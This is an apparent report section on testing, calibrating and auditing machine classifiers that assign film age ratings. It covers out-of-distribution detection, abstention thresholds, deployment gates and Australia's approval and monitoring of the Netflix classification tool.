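The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they examined, a single random input ran all the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. Their tool searched for inputs that activated unused neurons and made several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network steered correctly on an image but towards a guardrail on a slightly darker version.

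Those errors were real, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such tools find faults because they search for inputs that fool the network, not because they reach high coverage. High neuron coverage can also be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons. A film classifier might reach similar coverage on 25 scenes from live-action dramas, without being tested on any animation.

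Studies that compare coverage directly with faults are also discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* compared neuron coverage with the number of different faults that a test set revealed. Across four small networks and five sizes of test set, only two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. A measure of how varied the images were did better, but its correlations were still weak, between 0.25 and 0.39. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined a more elaborate measure of coverage inside the network on 200 test sets, and found that sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer inputs designed to fool the network (correlation −0.54).

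More recently, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) have questioned whether some of these measures count as coverage at all. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, they argue that coverage should never fall when a team adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. They examined NLC, a measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.4%.

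The number of filled content cells meets all three requirements. But Kim and colleagues also stress that coverage is not the same as the ability to reveal faults. A team could fill all 60 cells with easy scenes and find no errors, even if the classifier mislabels harder ones. It should therefore choose scenes of varied difficulty and report the errors in each cell.

### Content that nobody has thought of

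The main objection to coverage testing is that nobody can list the attributes of content that doesn't exist yet. A team planning a test in 2015 would be unlikely to have included pictures made by a text-to-image generator. Even complete test results don't guarantee that a classifier will label a new style correctly.

The objection is correct, but it applies to fewer failures than it might seem. Helmet cameras and first-person games were common long before the Christchurch attack, so Facebook could have listed camera viewpoint as an attribute and noticed that it had few examples of real first-person violence. Anime was also well established when the BBFC's partners built a prototype that didn't really support animation. In both cases, the training data included too little of an existing kind of content.

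To track how much content is of a new kind, the team could have staff assign a random sample of each month's new titles to cells and count those that fit none. If that share rises from 1% to 6% in six months, the list of attributes is out of date. The team can then add the new style to the list and collect scenes for it, ideally before many children have watched it.

The count also gives a lower bound on overall recall. If the tested cells contain 95% of a catalogue's sensitive scenes and recall in each is at least 99%, overall recall is at least 94%, even if the classifier misses everything in the other 5%. For next year's catalogue, the team can only estimate the untested share from past years, and it could be much larger if a new style suddenly becomes popular.

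## Recognising unfamiliar content and withholding a rating

Coverage testing takes place before release, so it can't include a drawing style that first appears a year later. A system can also check every clip as it arrives. It scores the clip for violence and for how much it differs from the training data. If the clip differs too much, the system withholds its label and passes the clip to a person. Researchers call detecting unfamiliar clips "out-of-distribution detection" and withholding the label "abstention".

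### Four scores for unfamiliarity

Four common scores work with an already trained classifier. In the table, f_c is the classifier's logit for label c, p_c is the softmax output for that label, and z is the clip's embedding.

| Score | Formula | Unfamiliar if the score is | Unfamiliar clips it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The largest p_c | Low | Those that favour one label strongly over the others |
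| Negative energy | ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …) | Low | Those that give some label a high logit |
| Mahalanobis distance | The smallest (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | High | Those with an embedding near the average for a label |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖z − z_(k)‖ | High | Those with an embedding near k training clips |

The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its chosen label. As explained earlier, it is often far too high on unfamiliar images. But Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that it was usually lower on unfamiliar and mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones, so it could still help rank images by how far to trust their labels.

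This score is of very little use for a violence classifier with two labels. The animated stabbing that scored 0.018 for violence has a maximum softmax probability of 0.982, so the system would treat it as familiar.

The energy score uses information that softmax discards. In the earlier example, softmax gave the same result for a familiar picnic, with logits of 6 and 2, and for the stabbing, with −6 and −10. Their negative energies are quite different:

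- Picnic: ln(e⁶ + e²) = 6.02
- Animated stabbing: ln(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰) = −5.98

With a threshold of 3, the system would label the picnic and withhold a label for the stabbing. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compare two real photographs, one familiar and one unfamiliar, which had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images using confidence and 33% using energy.

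Energy fails if something in the unfamiliar clip raises a logit. Suppose the stabbing clip has the bright colours of a harmless cartoon, which give it logits of 9 and 5. Its negative energy is then 9.02, so it looks even more familiar than the picnic.

The other two scores compare embeddings. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes the first, the Mahalanobis distance. To compute it, engineers calculate the average embedding μ_c of the training clips with each label, and a matrix Σ that records how widely the embeddings vary around those averages. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. One new clip differs from the "harmless" average by 3 in the first number only, and another by 2 in the second number only. The first clip is further away by ordinary distance,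 but its Mahalanobis distance is (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.25, compared with (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 for the second clip.

An average can mislead for a label as broad as "harmless", which covers cookery programmes, cartoons and football. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) instead scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance from the new clip to its k-th closest training clip. If k is 3 and the three closest clips are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 away, the score is 0.7. Using the third clip instead of the closest prevents one odd training example from making a new clip look familiar.

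### New subjects and new styles

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods of detecting unfamiliar images. In its largest test, the familiar images were photographs of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection, and the unfamiliar images showed other things. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) separated subject from style more carefully. Its 31,807 photographs of 637 new subjects came from the same source as the familiar photographs, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing a different kind of picture. A second test replaced the familiar photographs with renditions of familiar objects, such as paintings.

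| Score | OpenOOD, near | OpenOOD, far | New subjects against familiar photographs | New subjects against familiar objects in new styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1% | 90.2% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

"Near" collections are harder to detect than "far" ones with every score, but for ImageNet this is partly true by definition, because Zhang and colleagues grouped the collections by how hard they were to detect. A text experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel is better evidence. They trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, then used its confidence to distinguish those articles from other text. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

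The last column of the table matters most for film. An AUROC below 50% means the detectors usually ranked a painting of a familiar object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of something absent from their training data. For nearest-neighbour distance, this happened 63% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem. When they counted familiar objects with a changed appearance as familiar, the AUROC for maximum softmax probability on the near collections dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%.

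Sensitivity to style can help with age ratings, because an animated stabbing is a familiar subject in an unfamiliar style. But a detector that reacts to every new style will also refer many films that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

A detector may also react to changes that hardly matter. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which a network still recognised with 98% confidence. The energy score ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images of new subjects, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 83.7% of them. Two newer detectors ranked the zoomed version above about 61%. A film with many close-ups could look unfamiliar for the same reason. Some detectors classed blurry pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar even when the network was untrained and its parameters were random.

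### Tests with vision-language models

Models that learn from images and text together should be more likely to recognise unfamiliar content. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP, one such model, was much better than an ordinary classifier on far content, but their results on near content were inconclusive.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a newer method of this kind. The system compares an image with the names of the known objects and with negative texts, which describe other things. If the image matches the negative texts better, it is probably unfamiliar. On Textures, one of the far collections, the AUROC was 96.7%, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images let through 18% of unfamiliar ones. On NINCO, one of the near collections, the AUROC was 84.2%, and a threshold set to the same standard let through 61% of unfamiliar images.

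These are the developers' own figures, and they don't show how well the method would recognise new styles because they concern new subjects. A film service could write negative texts such as "a scene in woodcut animation", but only for styles its staff can already name.

Training on a larger set of familiar data may also help detectors recognise near content. According to *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs tend to perform better on near content. The paper's own method used only 50,000 photographs and did best on far content.

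*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) added extremely unfamiliar material to several benchmarks and notes that even this can be hard for some detectors to recognise. Researchers had tuned many of the detection methods on ordinary photographs, so the paper also had to search for new settings for them on each benchmark. A film service would probably have to search for new settings too, and it would need some examples of unfamiliar film to do so.

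These tests judge each image by itself, but a system rating a film has the advantage of being able to combine results from the whole film. If a detector flags 5% of familiar clips and 40% of clips in a new style, it will flag about 30 of the 600 clips in a familiar film and 240 in an unfamiliar one. A rule that refers any film with more than 100 flagged clips would easily separate the two, unless something unusual, such as fog, is present throughout the familiar film. The rule would miss a conventional film with a single attack filmed on a helmet camera, so the service would need a separate rule for short runs of very unfamiliar clips.

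### Unfamiliar does not mean misclassified

A classifier can correctly label a clip in a style it has never seen and mislabel one that closely resembles its training examples. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that engineers should judge a detector by how well it catches wrong labels. In their experiments, very good results at detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and didn't show which detector was best at catching errors.

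In the hypothetical test of 1,000 sensitive scenes described earlier, a perfect detector of unfamiliar styles would refer all 50 unfamiliar scenes, 20 of which the classifier had already flagged. It would catch 30 of the classifier's 77.5 misses and leave the other 47.5, which were all in familiar scenes.

Yang and colleagues also measured how well each score detected wrong labels, counting every label for a new subject as wrong. On ordinary photographs and new subjects, maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the four scores, had the highest AUROC at 86.9%, followed by energy (83.1%), Mahalanobis distance (65.9%) and nearest-neighbour distance (55.0%). It was also the best when renditions replaced the photographs, at 76.1%. This measure matters most to a rating service, but the classifiers tested had 1,000 labels, and the result may not apply to a classifier with two.

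In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more fundamentally that neither low confidence nor a large distance shows whether an image comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier gives no known label a high probability, and a large distance means that the image's embedding is unusual. The classifier isn't trained to learn the features that would show a difference in distribution.

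In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell a dog from a cat, so its embeddings of the two almost entirely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated them with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A violence classifier could have the same problem if its training had never required it to tell a drawn stabbing from a drawn hug.

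Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- **Larger models.** They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with a very large pretrained model, this classifier had an AUROC more than five points short of perfect on the hardest collection.
- **Training the model to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most collections of new subjects. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance, which would be a serious cost if the aim is to label animation correctly.
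- **Adding an "anything else" label.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as anything else, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the model's own parameters.** This became less useful as the amount of familiar training data grew, because the model became more certain of its parameters without having learned anything about unfamiliar images.

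The objection is convincing about what the scores measure, but a rating service can still use a score that measures something other than unfamiliarity, provided it predicts the classifier's mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, low confidence predicted them fairly well. The "anything else" label could also work for known gaps. A service that lacks enough anime to train a violence classifier might have enough to train a model that recognises anime and refers it for review. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally improves detection, though it doesn't solve the problem.

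Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar content reliably, however many familiar examples it has. One difficulty is that the training data contain no unfamiliar clips to learn from. A detector that rejects everything unlike its examples may reject harmless films that the training data happened to lack, but a less strict one may accept a new style that the classifier can't handle. When familiar and unfamiliar material overlap, as when animators trace over live-action footage, even the best possible detector can't always separate them.

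Fang also points out that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice, and works out when detection is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the standard of success may be too strict. Uniform learnability requires the same number of training examples to be enough for any content. If the number can depend on the content, which is called non-uniform learnability, several of the negative results become positive. This is only partly reassuring for a film service, because it may not know in advance how many clips its content requires.

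### How many labels to withhold

A service that abstains also has to decide how often to do so. Selective classification deals with this choice using two numbers. Coverage is the share of items the system labels (it has nothing to do with the range of content in a test set), and selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong:

coverage = labelled items ÷ all items

selective risk = wrong labels ÷ labelled items

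The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every possible confidence threshold. If the confidence score is useful, risk falls as the threshold rises, because the system withholds its least reliable labels first.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a way to choose a point on the curve with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The user sets that limit and the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The program sorts a set of labelled calibration images by confidence and tries a series of thresholds. At each one, it counts the errors among the images it would label and calculates the highest true error rate consistent with that count. This uses the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for coverage testing, extended to allow for some errors. With 5,000 images, the program tries 13 thresholds, so it divides the permitted chance of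 failure by 13.

They tested this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, using a confidence level of 99.9%:

| Highest acceptable error | Images labelled | Error on labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| No abstention | 100% | About 6.5% |

The system had to withhold a label for about a fifth of the images to reduce the error from about 6.5% to under 1%. The guarantee looks somewhat too strong. For the 1% target, the program found about 31 errors among roughly 3,900 calibration images. Geifman and El-Yaniv's own formula gives an error limit of about 1.5% for that result at the confidence they chose.

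A low error rate isn't enough to justify an age rating, because a program that never flags anything will also have a low error rate if violence is rare.

### A limit on misses

Conformal risk control, a more recent method, can limit misses directly. The service collects n scenes that should all be flagged and runs the classifier on them. It then chooses the highest threshold at which:

(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

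Here α is the miss rate the service will accept. The extra 1 allows for the next scene, which could be a miss. With 1,000 calibration scenes and an α of 5%, the service can choose a threshold that misses up to 49 of them. With only 20 scenes, as in the earlier test on anime, the threshold can't miss any. With fewer than 19, the service can't guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% unless it flags everything.

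This method works with any classifier, even one with badly inaccurate scores, but a poor classifier gets a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms. The chance that the system misses the next sensitive scene is at most α, provided that the scene is exchangeable with the calibration scenes, meaning that nothing about its order or origin sets it apart from them.

The limit applies to the miss rate averaged over possible sets of calibration scenes and over kinds of content. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a threshold with a miss rate above α, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee limits how often that happens. Like overall recall, the average can also look acceptable when the miss rate on unfamiliar styles is high.

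### Why the guarantees weaken on unfamiliar content

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee and the conformal guarantee both assume that the calibration data come from the same distribution as the content the classifier is used on. But a service mainly wants the classifier to abstain on content that breaks this assumption.

Suppose a system labels 90% of familiar clips and gets 1% of those labels wrong. It also labels 60% of unfamiliar clips and gets 40% of those labels wrong. Unfamiliar clips make up 1% of the calibration set but 30% of a new catalogue.

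| | Calibration set | New catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar clips | 1% | 30% |
| Coverage | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Selective risk | 1.3% | 9.7% |

The error rate is more than seven times as high, although the classifier and threshold are the same. Coverage falls by less than nine points, so a service that tracked only how often the system abstained might underestimate the problem.

Engineers can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to the calibration clips that resemble the new catalogue. If 1% of the calibration clips are anime and 30% of the catalogue is, each anime clip should count about 30 times as much. The result then depends heavily on a few clips, and the method can't work if the calibration set contains no anime.

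Alternatively, the service can calibrate each medium separately, so that anime has its own threshold. This prevents good results on live action from hiding misses in anime, but it requires labelled anime scenes, and once the service has those, the style is no longer entirely unfamiliar. If nobody has collected scenes in a style, the service has to rely on the detector, which has no such guarantee.

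### Routing titles when reviewers are scarce

Withholding a rating helps only if the service has a sensible way to handle the unrated item. The case library for Xiaohongshu posts, described earlier, sends a post to a person when no past case is similar enough. A film service can do the same, but people take much longer to watch a film than to read a post, so its reviewers may not keep up.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 titles a month, of which 100 are in unfamiliar styles. As before, the classifier under-rates 5% of familiar titles and 60% of unfamiliar ones, or 105 titles. A detector flags 50 of the unfamiliar titles and 45 (5%) of the familiar ones, 95 in all. Officers have time to watch 60 titles in full, and they always rate them correctly. The service has to decide what to do with the other 35 flagged titles.

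The 35 flagged titles could be published with the classifier's rating, withheld until an officer is free, or published with a provisional rating one category higher. About a third of flagged titles are under-rated, so about 12 of the 35 are under-rated and 23 are rated correctly. Suppose that one extra category is enough for three-quarters of the under-rated titles, and that the classifier never over-rates.

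| What the service does | Under-rated titles published | Over-rated titles published | Titles withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers watch 60 titles chosen at random | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Officers watch 60 flagged titles, the rest keep the classifier's rating | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Officers watch 60 flagged titles, the rest wait | 73 | 0 | 35 |
| Officers watch 60 flagged titles, the rest get a higher rating | 76 | 23 | 0 |

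Withholding the 35 titles protects children slightly better than the provisional rating, but nobody can watch those titles in the meantime. The provisional rating prevents about three-quarters of the same errors and keeps every title available to adults, so it is probably the better compromise for most catalogues. It suits cartoons particularly well, because a mistaken PG reaches many children, but it is much less suitable for a sexual health documentary for 12-year-olds, because a provisional 15 excludes part of the intended audience. It also doesn't help when the classifier has already rated a title 18.

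The backlog grows by 35 titles a month under either rule. After a year, the service would have 420 titles waiting or with a provisional rating, and about 277 of the provisional ratings would be too high. The service should therefore tell parents that these ratings are provisional and set a date for an officer to review each one. If officers can't meet those dates, the service needs more officers or fewer new titles.

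A better detector would increase the workload. If it flagged 80 of the 100 unfamiliar titles instead of 50, the number of under-rated titles it misses would fall from about 73 to 55. But it would flag 125 titles a month in total, and 65 of them would go unreviewed.

Officers can use their time better by watching the flagged titles with the most expected wrongful exposures first, using the earlier formula, V × u × c. Suppose an unfamiliar cartoon will get 200,000 views and has a 60% chance of being under-rated, in which case 40% of its audience would be too young. Its expected number of wrongful exposures is 48,000. For an unfamiliar documentary with 20,000 views, the same chance of being under-rated and 2% of its audience too young, the number is 240, so an officer with time for only one should watch the cartoon.

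The officer should watch the whole title, because the detector shows only that the material is unfamiliar, not which scenes the classifier missed.

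## Conditions for release and continued use

Before a service uses a classifier to rate films, somebody has to decide whether the classifier is accurate enough. A deployment gate is a rule for that decision, written before anyone tests the classifier. It specifies who decides, what evidence they need and what happens if the classifier fails.

Setting the release rule before the test makes it harder to excuse a bad result. A team that has spent two years building a rating tool may persuade itself that under-rating 8% of anime is tolerable, but that is much harder if it agreed on a 5% limit beforehand. Someone who didn't build the tool should decide whether to release it, and the rule should name who will rate the films if the tool fails. Otherwise, a failed tool may still be released to meet the launch date.

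### An acceptance rule for each kind of content

Suppose a service will accept an under-rating rate of up to 5%. It can't simply compare the measured rate with the limit, because a small test can produce a low rate by luck. A safer rule passes a content cell only if the 95% upper bound on its under-rating rate is below 5%. If the tool under-rates k of n test titles, the bound is the rate p at which a result of k or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

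Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i titles from n. With no errors, this is the calculation behind the 3/n rule. The team should leave out titles that belong in the lowest category, since no tool can under-rate them. These are some invented results:

| Kind of title | Tested | Under-rated | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Who rates new titles |
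|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live action | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% | The tool |
| Hand-drawn family films | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | The tool |
| Computer animation | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 5.2% | People |
| Anime | 150 | 18 | 12% | 17.3% | People |
| Stop-motion | 0 | – | Unknown | 100% | People |

Computer animation fails even though its measured rate is lower than live action's, because 120 titles are too few to rule out a true rate just above 5%. The team can test more titles, but it should decide how many in advance. Adding a few at a time until the bound falls below 5% would make a pass by chance more likely.

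The service can still release the tool for the two kinds of title that passed. Suppose its next 500 titles above the lowest category include 350 live-action films, 30 computer-animated films and 85 anime titles. At the measured rates, the tool would under-rate about ten of the anime titles and nine titles of the other kinds it was tested on. Having people rate the anime would therefore prevent more than half of the expected errors, and they would have to watch only 17% of the titles.

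The service can use a cell to decide who should rate a title only if it can tell that the title belongs to that cell before anyone rates it. The distributor can supply the medium, language and year, but not the strength of the violence. The service can therefore use the cell for strong violence in anime to find errors, but not to decide who should rate a new series.

With 60 cells, a few bad ones could pass by luck, as in coverage testing. To keep the chance of even one such pass below 5%, the team can divide 5% by 60 and use the result in the formula. A cell then needs 139 titles without an error instead of 59. The rule also needs a limit on over-rating, because a tool that rated every film 18 would never under-rate anything.

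### Approval in Australia

In Australia, a rating tool can't issue official ratings until the minister responsible for classification approves it. Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool* explains that the department helps developers program their tool's logic and tests its accuracy. The minister then has to consider whether the tool:

- produces ratings and consumer advice consistent with the Classification Board's
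- can refuse classification, which means giving a film no rating at all because its content is unacceptable
- responds to changes in the national scheme
- reports its decisions to the public database.

The minister can attach conditions to a tool's approval and revoke the approval if the tool doesn't meet them. An approved tool's decision legally counts as a decision of the Board and applies to every other format of the identical film. If a tool under-rates a film for streaming, the disc version gets the same low rating.

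In the Netflix pilot, different people built, tested and approved the tool. Netflix built and adjusted it, and the department designed the tests. Trained assessors from the department watched the titles and recommended ratings, and the Board decided what each rating should have been. The minister made the final decision on whether to approve the tool.

The diagnostic phase ran from December 2016 to October 2017 and covered the 119 mostly hand-picked titles. After each adjustment, the department drew new titles from those the tool had rated since, so Netflix couldn't improve its results just by fixing the films already checked. The Board changed 33 of the tool's ratings during this phase.

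Netflix and the department then agreed that the tool was ready for the evaluation phase. The department randomly selected 127 titles from 473 that the tool had rated in November and December 2017. It chose the sample size to estimate the tool's overall reliability to within five percentage points, at 90% confidence.

A "broadly consistent" decision had a rating that matched the Board's or was one category too high in a borderline case. Its consumer advice also had to come from an agreed list and describe something in the film. Australian Classification reported that 118 decisions (93%) met this standard. Of the other nine, five were rated too low and four had unsuitable advice.

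These are good results, but the evaluation wasn't quite a pass-or-fail test for deployment, because the published report gives no minimum score that the tool had to reach. The evaluation also left some of the ten performance measures largely untested. One was the ability to refuse classification, but no title warranted refusal. Another was the ability to adapt to changes in the national scheme, which didn't change during the pilot.

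The tool would have failed the acceptance rule described above at a 5% limit, because although it under-rated 3.9% of the titles, the upper bound was 8.1%. The under-rating rate was higher at the boundary between M, which is only advisory, and MA 15+, which legally requires an adult to accompany anyone under 15. The Board gave 35 of the 127 titles an MA 15+, and the tool gave four of those 35 an M, a rate of 11% with an upper bound of 24%.

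The evaluation also would not have exposed errors on most unfamiliar kinds of content. The sample seems to include only one anime series, *Fate/Apocrypha*, which the tool rated correctly. With only one correct rating, the upper bound on the tool's error rate for anime is 95%, so the result is almost no evidence of how well it rates anime. Of the ten titles whose ratings differed from the Board's, four are Indian, including *Maya Memsaab* and *Daughters of Mother India*, which the tool rated too low. This may be chance, but the department could have checked by reporting errors by country.

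### What happened to the Netflix tool after approval

The minister approved the tool for continuing use in October 2018. The Board then watched 66 titles chosen at random from the 2,027 decisions that the tool had made that year. Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) gives the results:

| Compared with the Board | Pilot evaluation (127 titles) | 2018 monitoring (66 titles) |
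|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 92% | 74% |
| One category higher | 4% | 20% |
| One category lower | 4% | 6% |
| Broadly consistent | 93% | 89% |

The department suggested that the smaller sample might explain the fall from 93% to 89%. That is plausible, but the share of matching ratings also fell, by 18 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a thousand times.

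Most of the change was over-rating. For example, the tool gave a David Attenborough nature series a PG for "predatory animal behaviour", while the Board gave it a G. The department counted 12 of the 13 over-ratings as broadly consistent, so the headline figure did not reflect most of the change.

The tool may have become more cautious, or Netflix may have added different kinds of titles. The method of checking had also changed. In the pilot, the Board relied mainly on reports from the department's assessors, who watched the titles, although it could view the films too. In 2018, the Board watched every title itself. A service that wants to compare results over time should keep the method the same, or use both the old and new methods on some of the same titles.

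### Checks and revocations in 2024–25

The Board can revoke a tool's decision if it would have given a different rating, or if the consumer advice is misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate. It must then replace the decision with its own. Classification Board (2025) gives these counts for the year to June 2025:

| Tool | Decisions | Checks | Revoked | Rating raised | Rating lowered | Only advice changed |
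|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC (games) | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 | 1,892 | 300 | 1,649 |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Australian Classification's *Annual reports* also lists a report for 2025–26, so newer counts exist.

The Board revoked 83% of the IARC decisions that it and its delegates checked, but this rate can't be applied to all IARC ratings because the checks target games likely to cause problems, such as first-person shooters and games with simulated gambling. For films, the Board makes thorough checks mainly when a rating looks doubtful or attracts complaints or media attention. Decisions made by people are also often revoked when checks are selected this way. The Board thoroughly checked 79 decisions by accredited classifiers, who are trained people working for the industry, and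 revoked 49 of them (62%).

The Board closely examines few of the decisions made by classification tools. Tools made 7,254 film and television decisions in 2024–25, up from 2,296 in 2023–24, mostly because of the new Amazon tool. Thorough checks fell from 94 to 87, or from 4.1% of those decisions to 1.2%. Over the same period, the Board's full-time equivalent staff fell from 6 to 4.6, and the days worked by its temporary members fell from 466 to 91. The Board's *Classification 25–26 corporate plan on a page* lists inconsistent industry self-classification as a key risk.

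According to Australian Classification, all four tools use "algorithms and logic rules". The IARC tool applies fixed rules to developers' answers, and the Netflix tool apparently applies them to tags made by people. For Spherex and Amazon, its description leaves unclear whether people or a learned classifier supply the facts that the rules use. A learned classifier could miss the same kind of scene in hundreds of titles, so if a tool uses one, the department should test that step separately on each kind of content.

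### Parallel running and staged release

A tool that passes its tests can still fail on real titles. In parallel running, the tool and human raters rate the same new titles, and the raters don't see the tool's results. The service publishes only the human ratings, so the tool's mistakes affect nobody. If the service receives 20 new anime titles a month above the lowest category, it needs three months to collect 60, about the minimum needed to check the 5% limit.

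In the Netflix pilot, Australian viewers saw the tool's ratings from the start. The tool made 2,473 decisions, and the Board audited 252 of them. If the tool under-rated the rest at the rate found in the evaluation, about 87 unaudited titles were rated too low. The true number may have been higher, since earlier versions of the tool were probably less accurate.

After parallel running, the service can start to publish the tool's ratings for a small share of titles. It has to release the tool title by title because a film's rating should be the same for everyone, which rules out testing on a small share of users, as web companies often do with new features.

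Suppose a service receives 1,000 titles a month and expects the tool to under-rate 4% of them, but the true rate is 12%. If it uses the tool for everything, it publishes about 120 under-rated titles in the first month. If it starts with 50 titles and has people watch them all, it publishes about six under-rated titles, finds them quickly and can stop before the next stage. Titles with few child viewers are a sensible place to start, but good results on them don't justify using the tool on cartoons.

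The BBFC uses pilots in a similar way for streaming companies that want to rate their own titles. Advanced Television's *BBFC classified record number of movies in 2025* (2026) reports that Prime Video moved to full self-rating in July 2025 after a 12-month pilot. The article calls the pilot successful but gives no error rate.

### Why audits must include unflagged material

Once a tool is in use, checking only what it flags can't reveal how much it misses. Suppose two classifiers each process 10,000 clips, of which 100 are violent:

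| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
| Violent clips flagged | 95 | 60 |
| False alarms | 47 | 30 |
| Precision | 67% | 67% |
| Violent clips missed | 5 | 40 |
| Expected misses in 1,000 random unflagged clips | 0.5 | 4 |

An officer who reviews only flagged clips finds that two-thirds of them are violent in both cases. Classifier B flags fewer clips, but the officer can't tell whether it missed violent clips or the films contained less violence. The officer has to review unflagged clips to find out, and even 1,000 of them give only a rough answer. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 clips take a little over eight hours to watch.

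An audit of whole titles can be more efficient if it includes a larger share of the risky ones. Suppose a service publishes 900 titles in familiar styles and 100 in unfamiliar ones. Officers watch 60 of the familiar titles and find three under-rated, then watch 50 of the unfamiliar titles and find 30 under-rated. Each familiar title in the audit stands for 15 in the catalogue, and each unfamiliar one for two, so the estimate for the whole catalogue is:

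3 × 15 + 30 × 2 = 105 under-rated titles

Without the weights, the service would calculate an under-rating rate of 30% (33 of 110 titles) instead of 10.5%. A simple random audit of 110 titles would include only about 11 unfamiliar ones, too few to measure the problem well.

Australia's 2018 monitoring was a random audit of this kind, although it didn't sample unfamiliar titles more heavily. The 2024–25 report gives no result from a random sample of film decisions. A film rated too low may therefore not get a thorough check if nobody complains and nothing about the decision looks wrong.

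### Drift, complaints and rollback

A tool's accuracy can decline gradually, which engineers call drift. Services can check daily for early signs, such as a change in the average score or in the share of clips the tool flags as unfamiliar. These checks don't require anyone to watch the clips, but they can't show whether the ratings are right. Random audits are slower but more reliable.

Suppose a tool normally under-rates 4% of titles, and the service audits 100 random titles every three months. The service could set an alarm for nine or more under-rated titles. If the rate is still 4%, each audit has a 2% chance of triggering the alarm. That chance rises to 41% if the rate has doubled to 8%, and to 86% if it has tripled to 12%. The service may therefore need several audits to detect a small decline in accuracy, unless it uses larger samples.

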